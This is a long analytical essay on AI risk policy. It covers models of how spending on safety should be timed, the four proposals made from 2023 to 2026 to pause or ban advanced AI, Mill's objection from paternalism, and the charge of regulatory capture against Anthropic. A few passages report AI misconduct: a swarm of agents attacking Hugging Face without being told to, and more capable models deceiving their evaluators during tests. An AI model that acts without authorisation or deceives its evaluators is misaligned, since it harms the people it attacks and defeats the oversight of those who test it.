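The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model is not especially virtuous. In their simulation, the planner values the future less the further away it is, and spends nothing on safety until about 2049, when the yearly risk is about two-thirds higher than today. Yet risk eventually falls towards zero. If the model is right, humanity can become safe without most of the virtues on Ord's list, such as compassion or patience. This is a serious reply to the claim that only greater wisdom can close the gap.

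But the planner does have foresight and perfect coordination, and Ord says humanity lacks both.

Foresight matters because the best policy depends on how well safety spending works. The simulation sets β, which measures this effectiveness, at 2. The planner values humanity's future at roughly 200 times a year's consumption. Giving up 1 per cent of consumption would lower the risk by 0.002 percentage points, a benefit worth about 0.4 per cent of a year's consumption, so waiting is rational. But in an appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate a β of about 87 from two other researchers' estimates of what safety spending could achieve. At that value, the same sacrifice would cut the risk by more than half, a benefit worth about 12 per cent of a year's consumption. A government that did not know which figure was right could wait for decades when it should be spending heavily.

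On coordination, Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, argued in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* that the original model assumes away most of the problem by treating policy as a single worldwide decision. Countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are.

Even without rivalry, the risk would be higher if countries made decisions separately. Suppose the simulated world consisted of 25 equal countries, each counting only the benefits to its own people. They would wait about a century longer than the planner before spending anything on safety. By then the risk would be above 1 per cent a year, and humanity would have only about an even chance of having survived. Growing wealth would still bring the risk down eventually, but much later and from a much higher peak.

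Clancy notes some evidence that rich societies do give safety more priority. Health care takes a growing share of spending and research, and the cost of complying with American health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But people who buy health care mostly protect themselves and their families, whereas preventing a pandemic protects everyone. The trend shows that people value their own lives more as they grow richer, but it is weaker evidence that they will pay for the survival of humanity.

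Present spending on AI safety also looks far below optimal. In a second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that American policymakers place on a life. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. He adds that the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent from COVID-19. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified, even if future generations are given no weight. The newspaper DT Next reports that actual spending is 0.03 per cent of what Jones said could be justified. Many people think the risk is much smaller than Jones supposes, which may explain some of the shortfall. But if he is right about the risk, selfishness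 and impatience cannot explain it.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that alarm about extinction may not lead people to invest more in safety, because people who expect humanity to die out have less reason to invest in the future, including in preventing the extinction they fear. This effect weakens the optimists' argument that people will pay for safety because they have a valuable future to protect.

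Trammell and Aschenbrenner can answer that policy need not be optimal now, as long as it becomes optimal later. They think a policy failure would have to be severe and lasting to make slower growth safer. But they also give an example in which safety improves over time and does not respond to technology. The yearly risk is *A* divided by (1 + *t*)², where *A* is the level of technology and *t* is the number of years from now. If technology grows in proportion to the square root of 1 + *t*, humanity has about a 14 per cent chance of surviving forever. If it grows in proportion to 1 + *t*, or faster, the chance is zero.

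In this example, the capacity to manage power improves at its own pace and faster technology outruns it, which is the wisdom gap in mathematical form. Real institutions probably fall somewhere between this example and the planner, who adjusts policy at once. Legislatures did respond to industrial accidents with the compensation laws Ogburn described, but only after decades. Over a twenty-year delay, technology that grows by 2 per cent a year advances by about half, but if AI raised that growth to 10 per cent, technology would advance about sevenfold.

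*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a more recent model, treats the capacity to manage AI as a stock of knowledge that safety research builds up and that makes every later AI system less dangerous. At full speed, a leading laboratory devotes half its computing power to making AI more capable and 5 per cent to safety, and AI goes from automating programming to surpassing the best human scientists in 18 months. Safety research can continue during a pause in capability research, but the systems already in use remain dangerous every month. A pause therefore reduces the total risk only if the added knowledge removes more danger than the extra months create.

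## Calls to slow AI, 2023 to 2026: protection or paternalism

Between 2023 and 2026, campaigners, AI company employees and two members of Congress made four prominent proposals for restraining AI. The proposals differ on who should stop, for how long, and what would have to happen before work resumed. Critics reply that people who want to slow AI are deciding what technology everyone else may have.

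### What the four proposals ask

The earliest call is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It appeared in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, and gathered more than 31,000 signatures. In October 2025 the institute launched a one-sentence statement on superintelligence. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) reprints the statement with comments from signatories.

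In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Two months later Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It has not become law, and ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

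| Proposal | What it asks | Of whom | What would end the restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of March 2023 | Stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories, or governments if the laboratories do not act quickly | The passage of at least six months, which laboratories and outside experts would use to write safety rules |
| Statement of October 2025 | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | Nobody in particular | Broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in |
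| Letter of July 2026 | Support an international effort to create tools for pacing automated AI development | The US government | Nothing, since it restrains nobody yet |
| Bill of September 2026 | Ban superintelligence permanently, and pause work on advanced AI | Every person and company under US law | For the pause, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence that is fully staffed and has set clear rules |

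The pause proposed in the 2023 letter was narrower than the letter's title suggests. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), other AI research and the use of systems already on the market could continue. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one.

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wanted governments to have the option of slowing AI development, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories also disagree about how to use the option. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated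 slowdown or an indefinite ban, while a colleague promised to fight to "ensure we don't pause forever".

The bill goes furthest. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was trained with about twice that many, so the threshold is close to the one in the 2023 letter, although AI has advanced a great deal since. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

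The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". These include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that one such characteristic is enough for a ban, and that the ability to automate AI research counts as one. The sponsors said in their own press release that today's models can already do this.

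This is a serious problem with the drafting. If the sponsors are right about today's models, those models would still be illegal after the pause ended, because the ban on precursor traits would still apply. The sponsors want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which might make some models legal. But it would be hard to remove a model's ability to do AI research without damaging its ability to write software.

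### Tests in place of wisdom

None of the four proposals requires people to become wiser before restraint ends. Prince Harry, who signed the 2025 statement, said that the true test of progress would be "how wisely we steer", but the statement does not make wisdom a condition for lifting its prohibition. Surveys of scientists and the public could help to show whether its two conditions have been met. The statement therefore avoids much of the objection that wisdom is undefined and the wisdom gap untestable, though its conditions have faults of their own.

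The 2023 letter called for safety rules that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in a criminal trial. As legal precedent, its footnote cited a far weaker international principle, that AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk". Most cars and medicines meet the weaker standard, but few people would call them safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The letter also left unclear whether training could resume after six months if the rules were not ready.

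The 2025 statement does not specify how many scientists make a broad consensus or which sciences count. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signatory, said the statement was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That fairly describes the condition about scientific consensus, but the condition about public buy-in goes further, because the public could refuse a system that every scientist considered safe.

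The bill's test for ending the pause is administrative. Officials can easily check whether a department has staff and rules, but a department with both could still regulate badly. A Congress that disliked the department could also refuse to fund it, and the pause would continue. The ban on superintelligence has no test for ending it, so Congress would have to change the law even if scientists agreed that they could build superintelligence safely.

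### The charge of paternalism

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, answered the 2023 letter with a parody. He tweeted that the year was 1440 and the Catholic Church had called for a six-month moratorium on the printing press: "Imagine what could happen if commoners get access to books!" In his manifesto, Andreessen similarly accuses unelected experts of "playing God with everyone else's lives". As thezvi notes, many people also cry "international tyranny" at any attempt to prepare for cooperation on AI.

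An argument about consumers strengthens this charge. After Sanders proposed a moratorium on new data centers earlier in 2026, Reason's *AI relies on data centers* (2026) replied that AI companies earn revenue by offering people a service worth more than its price. If adults choose to buy something and judge that it makes them better off, the government seems to need a good reason to stop them.

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued for the harm principle, which holds that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others: "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." A law is paternalistic in the strict sense if it restricts adults solely for their own good, however mild or burdensome it is.

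Mill gives the example of a person about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, since he presumably does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is merely risky and he knows it, Mill thought others should warn him and let him decide.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also used a bridge when he criticised "Pacing the Frontier" as too mild. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2 to 20 per cent chance or a more than 90 per cent chance of destroying civilization, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, "it'd be closed immediately." Mill's traveller risks only his own life, whereas the risk from superintelligence falls on everyone, including people who never chose to take it. *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by a signatory of the 2025 statement, gives this harm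 to others, rather than anyone's own good, as the main reason for signing: without a global consensus, "the risks will be shared by all, but the upside won't."

The bridge comparison also shows why the buyer's consent is not enough. The price of an AI service reflects its worth to the customer, but not any danger to people outside the sale. If the risk is real, LeCun's parody fails for a similar reason, because readers of a printed Bible could not have killed everyone else by accident.

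### Which proposals are paternalistic

None of the four is paternalistic in its main purpose by Mill's standard, because each would restrain developers, or prepare to restrain them, chiefly to protect other people.

"Pacing the Frontier" is the clearest case, since it forces nobody to do anything. Even the controls it prepares for would partly give the signers what they want. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill imagined factory workers who would all be better off with a nine-hour day but could not get one unless nearly everyone stopped at nine hours. He thought a law might help them, "not to overrule the judgment of individuals" but to put it into effect. Companies that would slow down if their rivals did are in the same position. But the signers made up only about 10 per cent of the staff at Anthropic and 3 per cent at OpenAI, and a binding rule would also cover colleagues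 and companies that disagreed.

Some of the supporting arguments are closer to paternalism. The 2023 letter asked whether people should automate away all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who signed the 2025 statement, complained that AI companies would "turn us all into slop junkies". Protecting adults from videos they choose to watch is paternalistic. These complaints concern the everyday version of the wisdom gap, and the case for preventing extinction does not depend on them.

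The language of the wisdom gap can also invite paternalism. Mill exempted children from his harm principle. He also exempted whole societies that he considered backward, and thought despotism over them was legitimate if it improved them. Someone who calls humanity a child therefore gives it the one description under which Mill would have let others rule it for its own good. An argument from harm to others avoids this problem, because a government can forbid even a sensible adult to endanger the neighbours.

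A restriction can be unjustified even if it isn't paternalistic. Mill wrote that society may step in where there is "a definite risk of damage" to others, but he denied that it always should. Reason's complaint that the bill punishes AI for what it could do rather than for harm it has done is about how definite the risk has to be. Mill accepted that governments may prevent crimes as well as punish them, though he thought the power to prevent was much easier to abuse. Punishment is no use after extinction, so prevention is the only option if the risk is real. But a law against a long list of traits that "could lead to" superintelligence will also cover systems that endanger nobody.

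A restriction must also reduce the harm. Casar acknowledged that some people object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. If foreign developers carried on, Americans would lose the benefits of advanced AI while still facing much of the risk. The bill would direct the government to seek agreements with other countries, but the pause would start at once.

### What delay would cost

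Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". In a February 2026 working paper, "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence", Bostrom tries to work out how much risk would be worth taking to avoid those deaths. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he supposes that superintelligence could cure most of what kills them, including ageing.

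His simplest calculation counts only people alive today. On average they have about 40 years left. If medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, their life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Building superintelligence then raises the average person's life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

where *p* is the probability that it kills everyone. The inequality holds for any *p* below about 97 per cent.

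This result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 healthy years to the remaining 40, the highest acceptable risk would be one in three. The calculation also compares building superintelligence now with never building it. The 2023 letter, however, asked for a six-month pause, and the 2025 statement allows the prohibition to be lifted eventually.

The calculation is quite different for a short delay. Suppose that superintelligence would end nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived, but has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. About 31 million people, or 0.4 per cent of the world's population, would die during a six-month delay. The delay would still save lives on average if it cut the risk to below about 9.7 per cent. In Bostrom's more detailed models, which allow for progress in safety, the best course under many assumptions is to move quickly until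 superintelligence is within reach and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

People who give weight to future generations would accept much longer delays. Bostrom's own 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste", calculated that for a utilitarian who counts everyone who might ever live, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The later paper is consistent with this because it deliberately leaves out people who do not yet exist. But this means the strongest case for speed sets aside the future that makes existential risk seem so important to Ord.

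Bostrom's comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A surgeon normally needs the patient's permission, and one patient cannot agree to an operation on everybody else. A person with a fatal disease might reasonably accept a large risk for a chance of a cure, but a company that took the same risk would impose it on eight billion people.

Several supporters of the 2025 statement deny that people would lose so much by waiting. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, says people want powerful tools for science and medicine, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary". If narrower AI can cure most diseases, people would lose much less under a ban on superintelligence. This reply helps the bill's sponsors less. Casar said he was excited about medical breakthroughs and that the bill would not pause all AI, but its pause would cover general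 models that researchers could use to look for those breakthroughs.

### What the public thinks

"Most adults think AI is developing too fast", an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, reported that 64 per cent of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. Most supporters of each party chose "too fast". AP-NORC usually draws its samples from a panel that it recruits at random from American households, so they are more representative than the signatories of an open letter.

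The question was about speed, not any particular remedy. People might think AI is developing too fast because they fear extinction or worry about their jobs, children or electricity bills. Their answers also don't show what they would give up to slow it. The climate poll that Taymon cited suggests that support for action can fall sharply once people hear the price.

The Future of Life Institute asked more directly about superintelligence in a poll of 2,000 US adults in the autumn of 2025. It reported that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation, and 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because the 95 per cent includes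 people who were unsure as well as those who gave any other answer. The institute is also a campaigning organisation and commissioned the poll itself, though AP-NORC's later finding makes it less likely that the institute's wording produced the general unease.

Opinion on AI varies between countries. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans. Ipsos's "Global Attitudes on AI 2026", which covers 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Ipsos usually surveys people online, and in many poorer countries its samples are more urban and better educated than the population, which may explain some of the enthusiasm. Questions about daily life also reveal little about how people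 would weigh a risk of extinction.

### What a majority can settle

Majority support greatly weakens the charge of elitism, at least in the United States. Academics and wealthy donors are among those who want AI to slow down, but most Americans want that too. Supporters of restraint also accuse the companies of elitism. The 2023 letter objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", and in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Sanders says that the future of humanity cannot be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". Some of the companies' own employees agree that the public should decide. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed "Pacing the Frontier", wants democratic processes to set the pace, but says they cannot work unless companies disclose what they are building.

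But a majority can want restraint without choosing the people who carry it out. Experts would write the department's rules, and scientists would decide when the 2025 statement's safety condition had been met.

Majority support does even less to answer the charge of paternalism. Mill wrote *On Liberty* largely because he feared what majorities would do to individuals, and he attacked Maine's ban on selling alcohol even though elected legislators had passed it. If a restriction exists only to protect people from themselves, the minority has the same complaint however many voters support it. The four proposals would avoid this complaint even if they were unpopular, because AI may harm other people.

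Polls also cannot show that the danger is real or that a pause would reduce it. Most respondents have no special knowledge of either question, and their views may change with the news or with advertising by either side. The 2025 statement makes public support a condition for ending the prohibition. An advertising campaign could win that support without making superintelligence any safer, although the separate requirement for scientific consensus gives some protection.

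The statement also does not specify which public has to agree. If Americans' consent were enough, they could accept a risk of extinction on behalf of everyone else. But requiring every country's consent would let a single government deny the rest of the world a technology that most people wanted and scientists considered safe.

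## Warnings from industry insiders: the charge of self-interest

Many public warnings about new technology come from people who helped build it. They understand the products, but they may also gain from raising the alarm. A repentant designer can become a sought-after speaker, and a company can win rules that hurt its rivals. Critics of the Center for Humane Technology, which former technology workers founded in 2018, said it asked too little of the industry and so protected it. Critics of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, say he asks for rules that would suit Anthropic.

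### Humane design and its critics

Tristan Harris founded the Center with Aza Raskin, another designer, and others. Its early advisers included Roger McNamee, who had invested in Facebook, and John Zimmer, then president of the taxi company Lyft. They thought companies could make phones and apps healthier by making them less addictive and manipulative.

Ben Tarnoff and Moira Weigel, who write about technology and politics, attacked this programme in a Guardian essay of May 2018, reprinted as Pocket's *Why Silicon Valley can't fix itself*. They called it "tech humanism" and argued roughly as follows:

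1. A few corporations own the services on which people conduct their digital lives, and they profit by extracting data from them.
2. That is a problem of power, so people can solve it only together, through politics.
3. Tech humanists describe it as a problem of health and humanity, and expect designers to solve it. In a passage that runcifex (2018), in *Nothing to lose but their personal data siphons*, quoted on the website MetaFilter, Tarnoff and Weigel wrote that this approach serves to "personalise and depoliticise" the matter.
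4. Companies can therefore make superficial changes that soothe public anger and leave them stronger than before.

Tarnoff and Weigel's main example was Facebook. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg borrowed Harris's slogan, "time well spent", and announced that changes to the site had cut the time people spent on it by about 50 million hours a day. Tarnoff and Weigel thought the change might be good for business, because exchanges between friends produce more valuable data than idle scrolling. It did the company no obvious harm. Facebook's revenue rose by 37 per cent that year, although it had grown even faster the year before.

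Tarnoff and Weigel also doubted that there is a fixed human nature for designers to respect, since people have always changed along with their tools. Somebody has to decide what counts as humane, and they wanted everyone to share that decision. Their argument resembles the objection that talk of a wisdom gap makes some group the judge of everyone's maturity.

In *Cyborg Discourse is Useless*, published on The Frailest Thing, the technology critic L. M. Sacasas agreed that companies would absorb the tech humanists' criticism and grow stronger from it. But he thought that adjusting the apparatus would not be enough if the apparatus itself was inhumane. If he is right, giving it new owners would not be enough either.

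Other critics objected to the reformers themselves. Longreads' *Can Tech Become Ethical If It Learns to Be Mindful First* (2019) describes the audience at one of the Center's presentations in a San Francisco concert hall as "the concerned citizens of Silicon Valley". In "The Prodigal Techbro" (2020), the writer Maria Farrell argued that former technology executives who repent receive attention and sympathy, while activists who had criticised the same companies for years, often for little money, remain obscure.

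Farrell's complaint is partly about fairness, and an unfair share of attention does not make a warning false. The complaint is more relevant to remedies, because reformers with friends and investments in an industry may be slow to suggest breaking it up.

Tarnoff and Weigel described the Center's first programme well, but the Center later went beyond design, which counts against the charge that it kept politics out. spiked's *Why Silicon Valley is turning against the machines* (2019) already associated Harris and other insiders with a "spectre of regulation". In 2024 the Center gave expert help to a mother who sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her son's suicide.

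### Amodei's warning and his plan

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, opens with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*. An astronomer says that if she could ask an alien civilization one question, she would ask how it survived its technological adolescence. Amodei then writes that "humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" and that it is unclear "whether our social, political, and technological systems possess the maturity to wield it".

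Amodei makes the wisdom gap argument in nearly Sagan's terms, but his company is producing the power. He doesn't say in this sentence who is handing it over. Tarnoff and Weigel's criticism of the Center applies here too, because calling humanity immature spreads the responsibility over eight billion people, even though a few companies decide what to train. Amodei is more direct elsewhere in the essay. He describes AI companies themselves as the "next tier of risk", a phrase that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted, and calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilization finds it hard to restrain.

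In January he wanted only light regulation. He warned that rules often backfire, that some companies made to pay for compliance doubt the danger and might be right, and that badly chosen tests would become "safety theater". He favoured laws requiring large developers to publish their safety practices, and called substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". By June he wanted binding rules. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's proposal included fines that were tied to a company's global revenue and rose with repeated violations.

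In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for a slowdown and gave two reasons. AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into an outline for legislation in November. He still rejected a pause as both infeasible and undesirable. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes his proposals:

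- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing.** Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test the models. The government could block a release, and even internal training or use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
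- **A limit on self-improvement.** Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next.
- **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei's critics disagree about what is wrong. On the left, Noah considers Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it (*There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, 2026). On the right, The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) asks why officials would judge safety better than the people who build the models. Aviation regulators, by contrast, have decades of crashes to study, and Amodei admits that more intelligent models are better at deception during tests.

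That is a good objection to the testing proposal, and it has little to do with anyone's motives. It is less effective against embedded evaluators and waiting periods, because someone can check whether a company has waited 60 days without understanding what goes on inside a model. It is also no reason to trust the companies, since they face the same deceptive models and have money at stake.

Some people who worry more about AI than Amodei does find him timid. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a response to his January essay on the forum LessWrong, complains that the world is on a path likely to kill everyone while "the responsible one" offers a slight moderation. Amodei argued in January against predictions of doom and in favour of modest laws, which would be odd if he were exaggerating danger to obtain strict rules.

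### How regulatory capture would work

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation in October 2025. He said Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that hurt start-ups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing". In Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance had already suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports. Sacks repeated the charge against the November plan, Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026).

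Capture can begin with the law itself, because much of the cost of obeying a rule is fixed. Every company needs lawyers, security staff and people to write reports, however little it sells. Suppose this costs $10 million a year. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports that Anthropic was heading for annual revenue of $65 billion. Anthropic would then pay about 0.015 per cent of its revenue, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would pay 20 per cent. Anthropic could still gain from the rule if it kept the start-up out of the market.

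Capture can also develop after a sound law has passed. An agency needs expertise that few people outside the industry have, so it hires from the companies and consults them. The companies also follow its decisions much more closely than the public does. Amodei's plan would be vulnerable to capture because an agency that could block training would make decisions worth billions of dollars to the firms it supervised.

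The charge of self-interest does not require anyone to be lying. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a coalition of "bootleggers and Baptists" behind laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because they removed legal competition for the day. Politicians could accept the bootleggers' help and quote the Baptists in public.

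Andreessen applied the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI in "Why AI Will Save the World", a June 2023 essay published a few months before his manifesto. In his account, the Baptists sincerely believe AI may destroy humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who hope regulation will protect them from start-ups and free software. He expected the bootleggers to get what they wanted. He also wrote that anyone who draws a salary or grant to foster panic about AI is probably a bootlegger, which would cover most full-time safety researchers.

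Bootleggers usually affect the form of a rule more than the reason for it. In 1977, for example, Congress tightened the law on sulphur pollution from new coal power stations. Burning low-sulphur coal from the western states would often have been a cheap way to comply. But the law led to a rule requiring every new plant to remove a large percentage of its sulphur, so even plants that burned low-sulphur coal had to install expensive scrubbers. That protected eastern mines, whose coal was dirtier. The pollution was real, and environmentalists wanted to reduce it, but the miners and mine owners got a rule that suited them.

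### Who would bear the rules

Amodei replied to the charge in August 2026. He said Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage, and that many of the rules it supports exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget.

New York's RAISE Act, which Anthropic supported, broadly confirms his point. The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026) reports that the law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The start-up in the example above would therefore pay nothing to comply. The law takes effect in January 2027.

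California's SB 53 still covers some companies below the same threshold, although Amodei writes in a footnote that it does not apply to them "at all". A smaller company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical incidents. Few companies of that size can afford to train such a model, so the law still places almost no burden on ordinary start-ups.

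Exempting small companies also makes the laws less protective, because a company with no revenue could still build a very dangerous system. Investors sometimes give a laboratory billions of dollars before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without releasing a product.

Sacks has a better case against a draft federal bill. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his complaint that the draft, which he says Anthropic wrote, treats every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier AI. A training run of that size takes roughly seven million hours on an H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. At $2 an hour, that is about $14 million, which many start-ups could raise. The price will probably fall, and a fixed threshold would then cover more small companies every year. Adding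 a revenue threshold like New York's would remove most of the problem.

The exemptions do not entirely clear Anthropic of self-interest, because its main competitors are large. A company can gain from a rule that it already follows if its rivals do not. Anthropic has invited embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would change little at Anthropic and more at other companies. But this advantage is limited, since companies like Google can easily afford a few evaluators.

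Pacing raises a different suspicion, that a company near the front might like a speed limit because nobody could then overtake it. But companies further back could develop freely until they reached the frontier, so the leader would lose much of its lead. Whether Anthropic would gain overall depends on details that Amodei has not settled.

Anthropic has also accepted some delays before any law required them. Stanton reports that the company now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving later ones, and that it postponed training its next model from November to January. These steps are some, but not strong, evidence of sincerity. The voluntary wait is at most a quarter as long as the one Amodei would impose on everyone. He would attribute the difference to competition, and says that even if most companies behave safely, "the defection of one company" can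 put the public at risk.

Kahn thinks the public is better off with some regulation even when large firms can comply more easily. San Francisco restaurants must follow many rules, which large chains probably handle more easily than family businesses, yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants. This example counters the claim that regulation always destroys competition, but it is less relevant to frontier AI, where the cost of computing power already keeps most companies out and a further barrier might matter more.

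### What interest does to a warning

DuPont opposed limits on CFCs for years, then supported limits in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell substitutes. Its interest had changed, but CFCs destroyed ozone at the same rate throughout. An interested party can be right, so anyone who wants to know whether a danger exists has to look at the evidence.

A warning alone is weaker evidence when the person giving it has an interest in the matter. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a technology is very dangerous. An independent expert would warn about it 80 per cent of the time if it was dangerous and 10 per cent of the time if it was not. This expert's warning should raise the estimate to about 47 per cent. A chief executive who profits from alarm might warn 90 per cent of the time if the technology was dangerous and 60 per cent of the time if it was not. The same warning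 from the executive should raise the estimate only to about 14 per cent. If the executive would give the warning in any case, the estimate should stay at 10 per cent, not drop to zero as people sometimes imply when they call a warning mere marketing.

It is unclear whether Amodei's warnings serve his interest. Talk of danger can make a product sound powerful, and Anthropic may gain from its reputation for caution. But in the podcast discussion where Sacks repeated his charge, the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei was turning the public against AI and feeding opposition to data centers. Anthropic needs data centers too. Sacks and Baker can both be right if Anthropic loses less than its rivals do, but Anthropic would then be doing serious harm to its own business to gain an advantage.

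Opponents of regulation have interests of their own. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* points out that Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. He denied using his office to benefit himself. Andreessen's firm invests heavily in AI start-ups, and in 2025 it helped launch a political fund of more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026.

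By Andreessen's own standard, both sides have "bootleggers", people who stand to profit if their side prevails. An investor's reassurance therefore deserves as much skepticism as a chief executive's warning. Their arguments can still hold even if their word carries no weight. Sacks says that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize", for example, and that worry would be just as serious if he had never invested.

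Readers can accept some of Amodei's claims with little trust in him, because other people can check them. Hugging Face knows that it suffered an attack, and the research organisation METR investigated what the agents did. His forecast that a swarm could take over much of the internet within a year depends far more on his judgement, so his interests matter more there. They also matter more for his statement that society lacks maturity, because he offers no measurement of it.

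### Insiders who resigned

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote in a post that AI's own builders sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Forlini (2026) reports that the post had more than 150 million views within two days. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, Nolan (2026) quotes Coxon's charge that the companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

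Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and its employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, but these might lose value if his warning led to strict regulation, so owning them mostly gives him a reason to keep quiet.

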